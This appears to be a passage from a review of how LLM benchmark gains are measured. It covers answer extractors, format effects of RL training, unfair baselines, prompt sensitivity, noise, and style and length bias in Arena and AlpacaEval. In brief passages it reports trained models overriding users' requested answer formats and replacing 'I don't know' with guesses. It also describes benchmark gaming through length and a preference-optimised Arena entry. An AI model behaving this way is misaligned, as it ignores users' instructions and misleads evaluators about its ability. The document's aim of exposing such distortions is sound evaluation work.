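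Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model, with 30 billion weights, that works in English and eight Indian languages. They took a supervised fine-tuned version and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, structured output, tool use and multiple-choice questions. The model's score on MATH rose from 48.7% to 84.8%. The share of replies with a boxed answer also rose, from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%.

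They split the gain using the same arithmetic as score = q × u, plus a small term for credit given to unboxed answers. Pooled across all 5,000 problems, the gain is 34.8 points, of which 33.1 (95%) are associated with the higher rate of boxing. This percentage is not the share of the gain due to format, because nobody regraded the unboxed replies.

The model's AIME score in the same evaluation suggests that many of those replies were correct. Before the reinforcement learning, it already scored 72.9% on the 2025 AIME, a much harder exam than MATH, so it could very likely solve more than 49% of MATH. The training then added only 1.5 points on AIME. Regrading the stored MATH replies with a lenient extractor would be a more direct test.

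Raj and colleagues regraded a test on which the trained model did worse. The test asks for short answers from a passage in an Indian language, and the model's score for overlap with the reference answer fell by 19.3 points. Regrading to allow extra prose around the answer barely changed the drop. After training, 91.7% of the model's replies were in English, up from 8.7%. An English answer may still be factually right, but it doesn't give users the phrase they need from the passage, and a more tolerant extractor can't fix that.

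### When a learned format overrides the request

A format gain can be harmful, because the model may keep writing its answers where the grader looks even when a user asks for a different format. Chang and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with RLVR. They rewarded boxed answers in some copies and answers after hash marks in others, then asked every copy for each format in turn.

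That model supplied an answer after the hash marks in 95.5% of replies when asked to. The researchers ran the boxed training five times with different random seeds. The share of replies that followed the hash-mark request fell by 35, 36, 70 and 74 percentage points in four runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Two other wordings of the request, tried on 300 of the problems, gave the same pattern, with the same four runs getting worse.

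Almost all the replies without hash marks in those four runs had a boxed answer instead. When the researchers scored full replies with Math-Verify, the tolerant checker that Hugging Face used to rescore its leaderboard, the combination of training format and requested format made almost no difference to the scores on average. The models could still do the arithmetic but had become worse at following the format instruction, which a strict evaluation that asked for hash marks would have recorded as a large loss in mathematics.

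To test whether a model can learn a format preference without gaining competence, they fine-tuned the 1.5B Qwen model on two sets of 7,377 worked solutions that were identical except for the final marker. They measured preference as the strict score with hash marks minus the strict score with boxes. Training on the hash-mark solutions moved this difference from −56 to +54 points, while training on the boxed ones left it at about −55. The lenient score fell from 70% to about 55% in both cases, so the model trained on hash marks learned a new format while its answers got worse.

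The interference doesn't always occur. When they repeated the crossed design with OLMo-2 and two other formats, JSON and XML, the model followed more than 97% of requests at the start, and the effect was below one point in all three runs.

Replies can also contain two conflicting answers. On MATH-500, a copy trained to use hash marks gave the correct value in a box but a wrong value after the hash marks in 67 of 500 replies. In one, it derived [-50] and then wrote 50 on the final line. Whether such a reply counts as correct depends on whether the user wants the result of the working or the value in the requested place. An extractor that accepts either value would mark these replies correct and hide the disagreement.

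### False losses and false self-correction

Lyu's pilot with Llama-3.1-8B shows how format can lower a score. On 100 multiple-choice questions graded with the fixed extractor, the model scored 19 points lower after RLVR than its base model did. But the extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's replies and only 53 of the trained model's. Accuracy among those answers was slightly higher after training, at 75.5% against 73.8%. The extracted answers didn't cover the same questions for both models, so this doesn't prove that ability was unchanged, but the drop in the score comes from the replies in which the extractor found no answer.

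The extractors that look only for a box disagreed for reasons unrelated to the models' knowledge. One gave a change of zero because neither model had written a readable box. The other returned the whole reply when it found no box, and the scoring program then compared the reply's first character with the answer key. A reply that opened with the word "Answer" therefore counted as option A. With this second extractor, the trained model gained 5 points.

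In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. All 12 versions they compared showed a deficit on commonsense questions, which they put at 3.0 points and at first took for forgetting. When they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models were 1.7 points ahead. This shows that the deficit depended on how the models had to answer, but the extractor may not have caused all of it, because the second test required new outputs and removed the written reasoning.

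In the same study, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b left out the requested answer line in 70% of its replies. Its mathematics score was 74.6% over all replies but 92.2% over those that included the line. The replies with the line may have been to easier problems, but much of the model's apparent weakness was in replies that ignored the format. In a Qwen model from the same project, later RLVR reduced missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5%, which is a real improvement for any program that has to read the answer, though not an improvement in reasoning.

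Format can also make a model appear to correct itself. In a common test of self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its own reply and answers again. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the resulting change in score into three parts:

change in score = content change + recovered answers − lost answers

The content change comes from questions where the extractor finds an answer in both replies. An answer is recovered if the extractor finds no answer in the first reply and a correct one in the second, and lost if it finds a correct answer in the first reply and none in the second.

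In the researchers' early experiments, some models copied the placeholder "<answer>" instead of filling it in. Others ran out of output space because the review prompt led them to solve the whole problem again. With these prompts, a Qwen model with 2 billion weights appeared to lose 5.3 points on MMLU when it reviewed its answers. With repaired prompts, it appeared to gain 8.0 points, but the content change was −2.3 points. The apparent gain came entirely from cases where the extractor could read the second reply but not the first.

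The three-part split could still miss real corrections, since a model may change both its answer and its format at once. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the written reasoning from both rounds, added a short request for the final answer, and allowed the model to produce only valid answer symbols, so that every reply had a readable answer. Where unreadable first replies were common, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. For a 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the apparent gain from self-correction fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, still above the content change of 0.8 points.

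The remaining gap may exist because some of the unreadable replies involved real corrections, or because the added request helped the model settle on an answer. The request makes the model generate a new token, so it does more than reread the old text. The content change was also not always close to zero. Models with 4 and 9 billion weights improved slightly on TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, while the smallest models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

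### What evaluators should report

Most of these problems are easy to detect if evaluators publish a little more than the final score. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting its extraction rate on the base model, and rescoring the same outputs with a second extractor that can parse both models' answers. The base model's extraction rate is useful because developers can measure it before training.

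Kirouane and Petrocheilos add that a scorer should first look for the answer line the prompt requested, and that evaluators should report how often that line is missing. Their own scorer originally took the last option mentioned in a reply, so models lost credit when they gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. A tolerant extractor can therefore also be biased if one model writes longer explanations than the other.

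They also found that their scorer misread Greek numbers, in which a full stop separates thousands and a comma marks decimals. It read 114.200 as 114.2 and 3,5 as 35. This affected only five of 1,100 answers, but tests in English would not have revealed it.

With the crossed design, evaluators can also measure how often a trained model uses a requested format that differs from its training format. If they release the full outputs, other people can check all of these results without running the models again.

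### Better answers from the same model

If the second extractor is equally accurate on both models' outputs, a gain that remains after rescoring means that the trained model gives better answers. It may still be an elicitation gain. The 32B model's 10 to 13 points, for example, could come from a new ability or from more frequent use of one the base model already had. The stored outputs aren't enough to tell which, so finding out requires running the base model again.

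## Re-testing the base model under fair conditions

A poor test of the base model raises the reported gain, just as good training does. Researchers can check for this without changing the trained model by rerunning the base model with a better prompt, a suitable temperature and enough tokens to finish its answers. They can then see how much of the gain remains.

### Low starting scores in seven papers

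The quickest check is to compare a paper's starting score with other published scores for the same base model. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) did this for seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, using scores from Alibaba's releases and from a standardised evaluation. Most of the seven reported starting scores so low that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its base model had elsewhere. The likely causes of the low starting scores were a prompt format that didn't suit the model, weak answer extraction, a temperature other than the recommended one, a short limit on output, or no worked examples in the prompt.

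Two of the seven papers indicate the size of the effects. *Spurious Rewards* assigned rewards at random and still found a large gain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained repeatedly on a single problem. The standardised scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). All the figures are for MATH-500.

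| Training | Base model | Base score in the paper | Score after training | Standardised base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 |
| One problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 64.3 |
| One problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 72.8 | 51.7 |

Measured from the standardised base scores, the three gains shrink from 21.4, 28.2 and 36.8 points to 6.5, 14.9 and 21.1. But these differences compare scores from two setups. Chandak and colleagues didn't rerun the trained models, and better settings might also have raised their scores. The results are therefore good evidence that the published gains are unreliable, but weak evidence of how large the true gains are. The main argument doesn't require knowing the true gains. If changing the prompt or temperature raises the base model's score by many of the same points, those points are not evidence of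 better reasoning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues address part of this criticism in their own paper. They agree that much of their gain comes from fixing the model's format, and they tested whether anything else contributed. They had a second language model grade the 1.5B base model's replies, accepting a correct answer anywhere in the reply. It scored the base model at 35.8%, compared with 36.0% from the ordinary scoring program, so a more lenient extractor would not have raised the starting score. The base model's replies often degenerated into repetition (up to about 40% of them on MATH-500), and many of those may never have reached an answer.

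They then tested the base model without training, putting the training problem and a solution the model had written into its prompt. The 7B model rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, a recovery rate of 87%, and the 1.5B model rose from 36.0% to 59.0%, a recovery rate of 63%. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the recovery rates were 84% for the 7B model and 45% for the 1.5B model. The choice of example mattered a lot, since the four worked examples in Alibaba's evaluation code raised the 7B model only to 59.2%. For the larger model, one well-chosen example in the prompt produced most of the gain that training did. The smaller model's remaining gain is harder to explain this way, though a better prompt might recover more of it.

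### One model, four prompts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prompt alone can change a base model's score in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They tested the two Qwen2.5-Math base models on MATH-500 with four different prompting setups, always choosing the most probable token and allowing up to 3,000 tokens of output.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
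| Qwen's mathematics template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The 7B model got nothing right with the DeepSeek template, which describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and its answer between tags. Given only the question, it got 69%, nearly its score after training with random rewards in the first table. Liu and colleagues couldn't inspect Alibaba's pretraining data, but they suspect it included questions with their answers attached, which would lead these models to continue a bare question with a solution. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports sharp drops in performance when Qwen base models are given the official chat template.

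The template therefore determines how large the gain from training appears. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning under three of these prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, every run ended at an average of roughly 40% over five tests. The starting averages were 7.9% with the DeepSeek template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with the bare question. A developer could thus report a gain of about 32, 16 or 7 points for models that end up scoring about the same. Most of the 32-point gain is recovery of accuracy lost by using the DeepSeek template.

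They also found that the effect of the training questions depended on the template. Under the DeepSeek template, accuracy leveled off lower when the model trained on a narrow set of questions. Under Qwen's template, grade-school problems from GSM8K worked best and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Grade-school arithmetic seems unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the training appears to have elicited ability the model already had.

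A follow-up post to Spurious Rewards reports that surrounding the question with meaningless Latin-style placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt (apparently in percentage points, as in the paper). The placeholder text also beat the prompt from the standardised evaluation. In the paper itself, adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised accuracy by 15.0% for this model and 24.2% for the 1.5B one. The post accepts that different prompts make published baselines hard to compare, but maintains that the paper's findings about random rewards hold under several prompts.

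The bare question suits Qwen's models, but the Llama and DeepSeek base models that Liu and colleagues tried were more likely to answer the question when they had a template, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without one. Giving both models in a comparison the same prompt can therefore be unfair to either, so it is better to give each the prompt that suits it. But if researchers try fifty prompts on the 500 test questions and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck. Nobody would have chosen Latin filler without first seeing its score, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a "reasonable" prompt in the definition of a competence gain. Researchers can avoid selecting for luck by choosing prompts on separate questions, with equal effort for both models.

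### Noise on small tests

Even with a good prompt, two runs of one model can differ by more than the gain a paper reports. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random draws of tokens. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by as much as 15 points. That year's two exams have 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature also moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computing clusters moved its score by up to 8 points.

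Averaging over runs reduces this noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of r runs has a standard error of

standard error = s / √r

In the standardised evaluation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the reasoning of its large R1 model, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points and a standard error of about 1.5. Open-RS3, which other researchers made from it by further reinforcement learning, averaged 29.7%, a one-point difference that is well within the noise. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, averaged 37.0%, a difference of 8.3 points, or about three times the standard error of the difference.

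However, repeated runs can't make up for having only 30 problems. They measure how well a model does on those 30, and the model may have become good at them in particular. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore added the 2025 AIME, where DeepScaleR led by 8.0 points. DeepScaleR was the only retrained distilled model they tested whose improvement was robust across benchmarks.

Gains over true base models held up much better in re-testing. Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500 against the base model's 64.3%, and 43.8% against 29.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. It scored 28.0% on the 2024 AIME, well below the 43.3% that Liu and colleagues had published from a single run, but still above the base model's 20.7%. On the 2025 AIME, the two models scored almost the same (8.8% and 8.7%). Hochlehnert and colleagues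 call this overfitting. It could happen if developers choose among training runs by their 2024 scores, or if test problems leaked.

Supervised fine-tuning on the written reasoning of stronger models produced larger improvements that carried over better. Training OpenThinker-7B from an instruction-tuned Qwen model raised the score from 77.1% to 88.3% on MATH-500 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 AIME. The Qwen model had already learned to answer in a chat format, which leaves less room for the template effects that distort comparisons with base models.

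A standardised evaluation can still be unfair to a base model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 3.3% on MATH-500 in the standardised evaluation, but Wang, Yang and colleagues raised the same model from a similar starting score to 43.6% by training it on one problem. One problem can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so the 3.3% is probably a poor measure of what the model could already do. The same caution applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 64.3% in the standardised evaluation but 69.0% when prompted with only the question.

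### Matched budgets and fewer abstentions

Two models can also differ in how many attempts they get. If a trained model solves a problem when any of four responses is correct, while the base model has one response, the comparison favours the trained model even if the two are identical. A model that is right 30% of the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@4 of 76%. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to such comparisons and ask evaluators to plot accuracy against the number of samples for both models, with the same decoding settings. (An average over 32 single attempts is a different thing. It makes a score steadier without making it higher.)

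To see how much published scores depend on the setup, they retested seven trained models with one checking program, one family of prompts and an average over 32 attempts per problem. Open-RS3 fell from a published 46.7% on the 2024 AIME to 30.9%, close to the 29.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. STILL-3, another small reasoning model, fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. Eight of 14 published scores were higher than the retest and six were lower. The comparison is evidence that scores depend on the setup, but because it covers only trained models, it can't by itself establish how much of any model's lead over its base would disappear.

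Tu and colleagues also describe how a score can rise for a reason unrelated to the number of samples. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions without an answer that the grading program could extract, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. The training had mostly turned abstentions into guesses, and accuracy on the questions that both models attempted hardly changed (17.4% before and 17.1% after).

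Training a model to answer more questions can raise its score even if it also gives many more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 17% of them right, which is 102 correct answers. After training it answers all 1,000, does no better on the first 600, and gets 8% of the other 400 right, which adds 32 correct answers. Its score rises from 10.2% to 13.4%, but its wrong answers rise from 498 to 866. In the formula score = q × u, the extraction rate q rises from 60% to 100% and the accuracy u falls from 17% to 13.4%. The replies counted as unreadable before training included a useful one, "I don't know."

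Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce abstentions. A 32B model fine-tuned this way on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left only 76 questions unanswered. In DeepSeek's own pair of models, abstentions fell from 480 in the instruction-tuned V3 to 81 in R1. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so guessing can't explain all of R1's improvement. Tu and colleagues want evaluators to publish, with each score, how many questions the model left unanswered, its accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

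### Training every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed in 2025 that evaluators should train every model on the task before testing it, rather than search for the right prompt, so that no model gains an advantage from knowing the format already. They used supervised fine-tuning, which makes the result depend on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Wang and Heckel therefore replaced the fine-tuning with two rounds of reinforcement learning that need almost no data.

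1. In the first round, the model practises on one problem with a known answer. For MATH-500 this is a problem from the easiest of five levels. The model writes 32 responses at a time, and a program rewards the correct ones. This is meant to teach the format of the task.
2. In the second round, the model practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key. It again writes 32 responses to each, and the most common final answer serves as the correct one. Responses that agree with it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
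3. The evaluators then test the model on the benchmark and average over 32 responses per question.

Both rounds use a method that compares each response's reward r with the other rewards for the same question:

advantage = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 14 of 32 responses end in 72 and the rest are scattered over other numbers, the mean reward is 0.44. The 14 get an advantage of about +1.1 and the other 18 about −0.9, so training makes 72 more likely whether or not it is correct.

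Wang and Heckel applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to a range of models that other groups had fine-tuned from it. In the published scores, the fine-tuned models led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model had gone through the two rounds, the average lead nearly vanished, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned models. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written solutions, were the exceptions and stayed ahead.

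A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. Its base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, and the lead of the version trained with reinforcement learning shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. On OlympiadBench the remaining lead was 2.9 points, which is not so small compared with the base model's score of 9.6%.

A weakness of these before-and-after comparisons is that the "before" scores come from the original papers, each with its own setup, while Wang and Heckel measured all the "after" scores themselves. The change of setup may explain why the Llama model with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3% on MATH-500. For the 7B base model, the "before" score came from Liu and colleagues, whose MATH-500 results ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the prompt. A better template might have removed some of the 27 points without any training.

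### Does the control teach what it claims to reveal?

One objection is that this procedure trains the base model. Wang, Yang and colleagues had already found that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem raises its MATH-500 score to 72.8%, compared with 73.6% for training on 1,209 problems. The first round of the control is therefore close to the treatment being tested. The second round, majority-vote training, also began as a method for improving models. On this view, Wang and Heckel compared two kinds of reinforcement learning and found that they work about equally well, which reveals little about the base model.

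Their best defence is that the control adds very little information. It uses one answer from outside the model, and even a faulty answer seems to be enough. The problem that Wang, Yang and colleagues used requires computing the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8. The base model was already likely to get the other steps right. In the second round, all the "correct" answers come from the model itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled a 3B Qwen model 64 times per problem on MATH-500 and found that its most frequent answers were generally right. If a model answers correctly in 14 of 32 responses, majority-vote training can raise that number towards 32, which is the amplification that Li and Liu count as elicitation.

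The same study found that moderately common answers were unpredictably right or wrong, so some of the rewards must reinforce mistakes. The second round can also fail outright. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first round for a small Qwen model on a test of clinical diagnosis, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, which made its answers agree without making them accurate.

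They also checked for memorisation by running the procedure on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so it is unlikely that the models had just memorised answers to particular questions. But the check can't show whether the procedure taught the models better methods or revealed ability they already had, because a model that had learned better methods from the first 250 problems would also do well on the other 250.

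*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards in a similar role, suggests a more modest reading of such results. Training without feedback about correctness measures how well the base model can perform after further training, which is different from what it can do now. A control that changes the weights therefore can't rule out a competence gain. Wang and Heckel still showed that one labelled problem and some unlabelled questions produce most of the same improvement, which is awkward for the developers of the fine-tuned models.

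The stronger claim needs evidence from a model whose weights are held fixed. Some exists for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 75.4% with a single worked example in its prompt. Another test would be to sample the base model many times with a good prompt, take the most common answer to each question, and compare its accuracy with that of the trained model under the same voting procedure. If the base model did as well, the second round of training would have added no competence.

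The objection, however, strengthens the evidence for the distilled models' lead. If the control gives the base model more than it had, it should have helped the base model catch up, but the base model didn't. Wang and Heckel also put the distilled models at a disadvantage by cutting off every response at 3,072 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues had found that the distilled models lose accuracy when they can't write at length.

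## Adjusting human and model preferences for length and style

Many requests, such as for a cover letter or advice about a difficult landlord, have no stored solution that a program can check a reply against. Evaluators therefore show a judge, either a person or another language model, two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Judges may favour a reply because it is longer, tidier or friendlier, and that part of a preference score is a style effect. A second answer extractor can't remove this effect because there is no answer to extract, so researchers estimate how strongly length and layout sway the judges, then work out what the scores would be without that influence.

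### Imitation models that raters liked

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies, hoping to copy a strong model cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that these models mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, persona and way of following instructions, while their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving still fell well short. Learning to follow instructions is useful, so the models gained more than style. But crowd workers liked the results and had trouble noticing the remaining gaps, so their ratings made the models look much closer to ChatGPT than they were.

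In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A short answer is easier to notice than a wrong date, which takes knowledge or a search to spot.

Model judges can be just as undemanding. GPT-4o, for instance, strongly preferred the LIMA-trained copy of Llama 3 8B to the copy that was much better at arithmetic.

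### Turning votes into a ranking

The best-known collection of human preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research group LMSYS launched in 2023. It later became a company, first under the name LMArena and now as Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them. To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

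P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a lead of 0.45 in strength gives a win rate of 61%. Software picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Since only differences matter, the operators fix one model's score and measure the others from it. They also rescale the scores, conventionally so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which makes a 100-point lead a win rate of about 64%.

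β reflects everything that wins votes, so if voters like long replies, a model that writes them gets a higher β.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) deals with this by adding four covariates, which are extra inputs whose influence the regression estimates alongside the strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms are the differences between the two replies in length, headers, lists and bold text, and each γ measures how much that difference sways the vote. For length,

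z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

followed by a rescaling that lets the four be compared. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. When all four differences are zero, the formula reduces to the original one, so the new β values describe how the models would compare if their replies matched in length and layout.

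### A lead that shrinks

Take two made-up models, V (verbose) and T (terse), which meet 1,000 times.

| V's reply is | Comparisons | V wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than T's | 800 | 520 | 65% |
| Shorter than T's | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 610 | 61% |

The plain formula gives V a lead of ln(0.61 / 0.39), or 0.45, which is 78 points on the usual scale. To keep the adjusted version simple, let z be +1 when V's reply is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and write β for V's lead. The two win rates then give two equations:

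β + γ = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

β − γ = ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

Their solution is β = 0.21 and γ = 0.41. At equal length z is zero, so V would win σ(0.21), or 55%, of the comparisons, and its lead would be 36 points, less than half the unadjusted lead. None of the 1,000 comparisons involved replies of equal length, so the 55% comes from the formula, which assumes that length shifts the odds by the same factor whichever model benefits.

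### Which models moved

In LMSYS's data, length mattered far more than layout. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling puts the differences in standard deviations, as is usual, one extra standard deviation of length raises a 50% win rate to 56%, while the same increase in lists raises it to about 51%.

These coefficients depend on which other covariates are in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because replies with lists also tend to be long. The choice of covariates also affected the ranks.

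| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini's fall of twelve places may reflect only a modest change in score, because five models shared sixth place before the adjustment and such a change could separate them by many ranks. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every adjustment. Rankings moved similarly on a subset of harder prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

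A year later, a study of newer models with a different group of voters found similar results. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) draws on votes from users of the company's chat application, who occasionally saw two replies during an ordinary conversation. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length, layout and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Claude Opus 4 from 6th to 3rd. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without Markdown, the simple markup that chat applications display as headings and lists. Adjusting for Markdown use alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th.

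### Equal length in AlpacaEval

Collecting human votes is slow, so developers often use a model as the judge while they are still training. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

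The judge's bias toward long answers made the test easy to game. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this by adding a sentence to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when asked to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an older GPT-4 got with its ordinary answers.

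Their correction asks what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's decisions, where m is the tested model, b the baseline and x the instruction:

P(m beats b on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(D / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × h_x)

The θ terms are the models' general strengths. D is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length matters for this model. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the other, extra length adds little. The last term accounts for the difficulty h_x of each instruction, because the baseline may be much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. Dubois and colleagues then set D to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

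This correction narrowed the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed prompts from 41 points to about 10, with scores of 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, which a good correction should preserve, because an answer kept as short as possible may leave out something useful.

The older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model that Snorkel had trained on preferences wrote longer answers than the baseline and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, losing eight places. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that the models' developers had exploited the judge's preference for length, though the developers may simply have trained on preferences with the same bias.

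The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking had no style adjustment at the time, so it reflected human voters' preference for longer answers. If removing the judge's length preference did improve agreement with these voters, the judge probably preferred length more strongly than they did. The higher correlation doesn't show whether either ranking tracks correct content.

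*Style Outweighs Substance* compared model judges' preferences with concrete measures of alignment in SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found no correlation. A judge that agrees with voters is a good substitute for them, but this result gives reason to doubt that its preferences track accuracy, so the facts still have to be checked separately.

A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The uncorrected win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%. A simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. The short answers had lost and the full-length ones had won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large values of φ lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected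 figure.

A simpler method fared worse. It gives equal weight to the model's win rate when its answer is longer and its win rate when its answer is shorter. For V and T that gives (65 + 45) / 2 = 55%, the same as the regression. But in the truncation test, the cheating model gained 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the one that Dubois and colleagues adopted.

### Tone and the Llama 4 model

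Token and header counts don't capture everything about a response that appeals to voters. In April 2025 a Meta model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed it was the model Meta was releasing to the public, then noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the one they had voted for. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules.

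Later that month, Arena extended its style adjustment to cover the number of emojis and the tone of each reply. A Gemini model graded tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With both included, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

But the tone of a reply depends on the request as well as on the model. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena says this is likely because some visitors asked for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me". A good insult fulfills such a request, so treating its tone as a superficial bonus would be a mistake.

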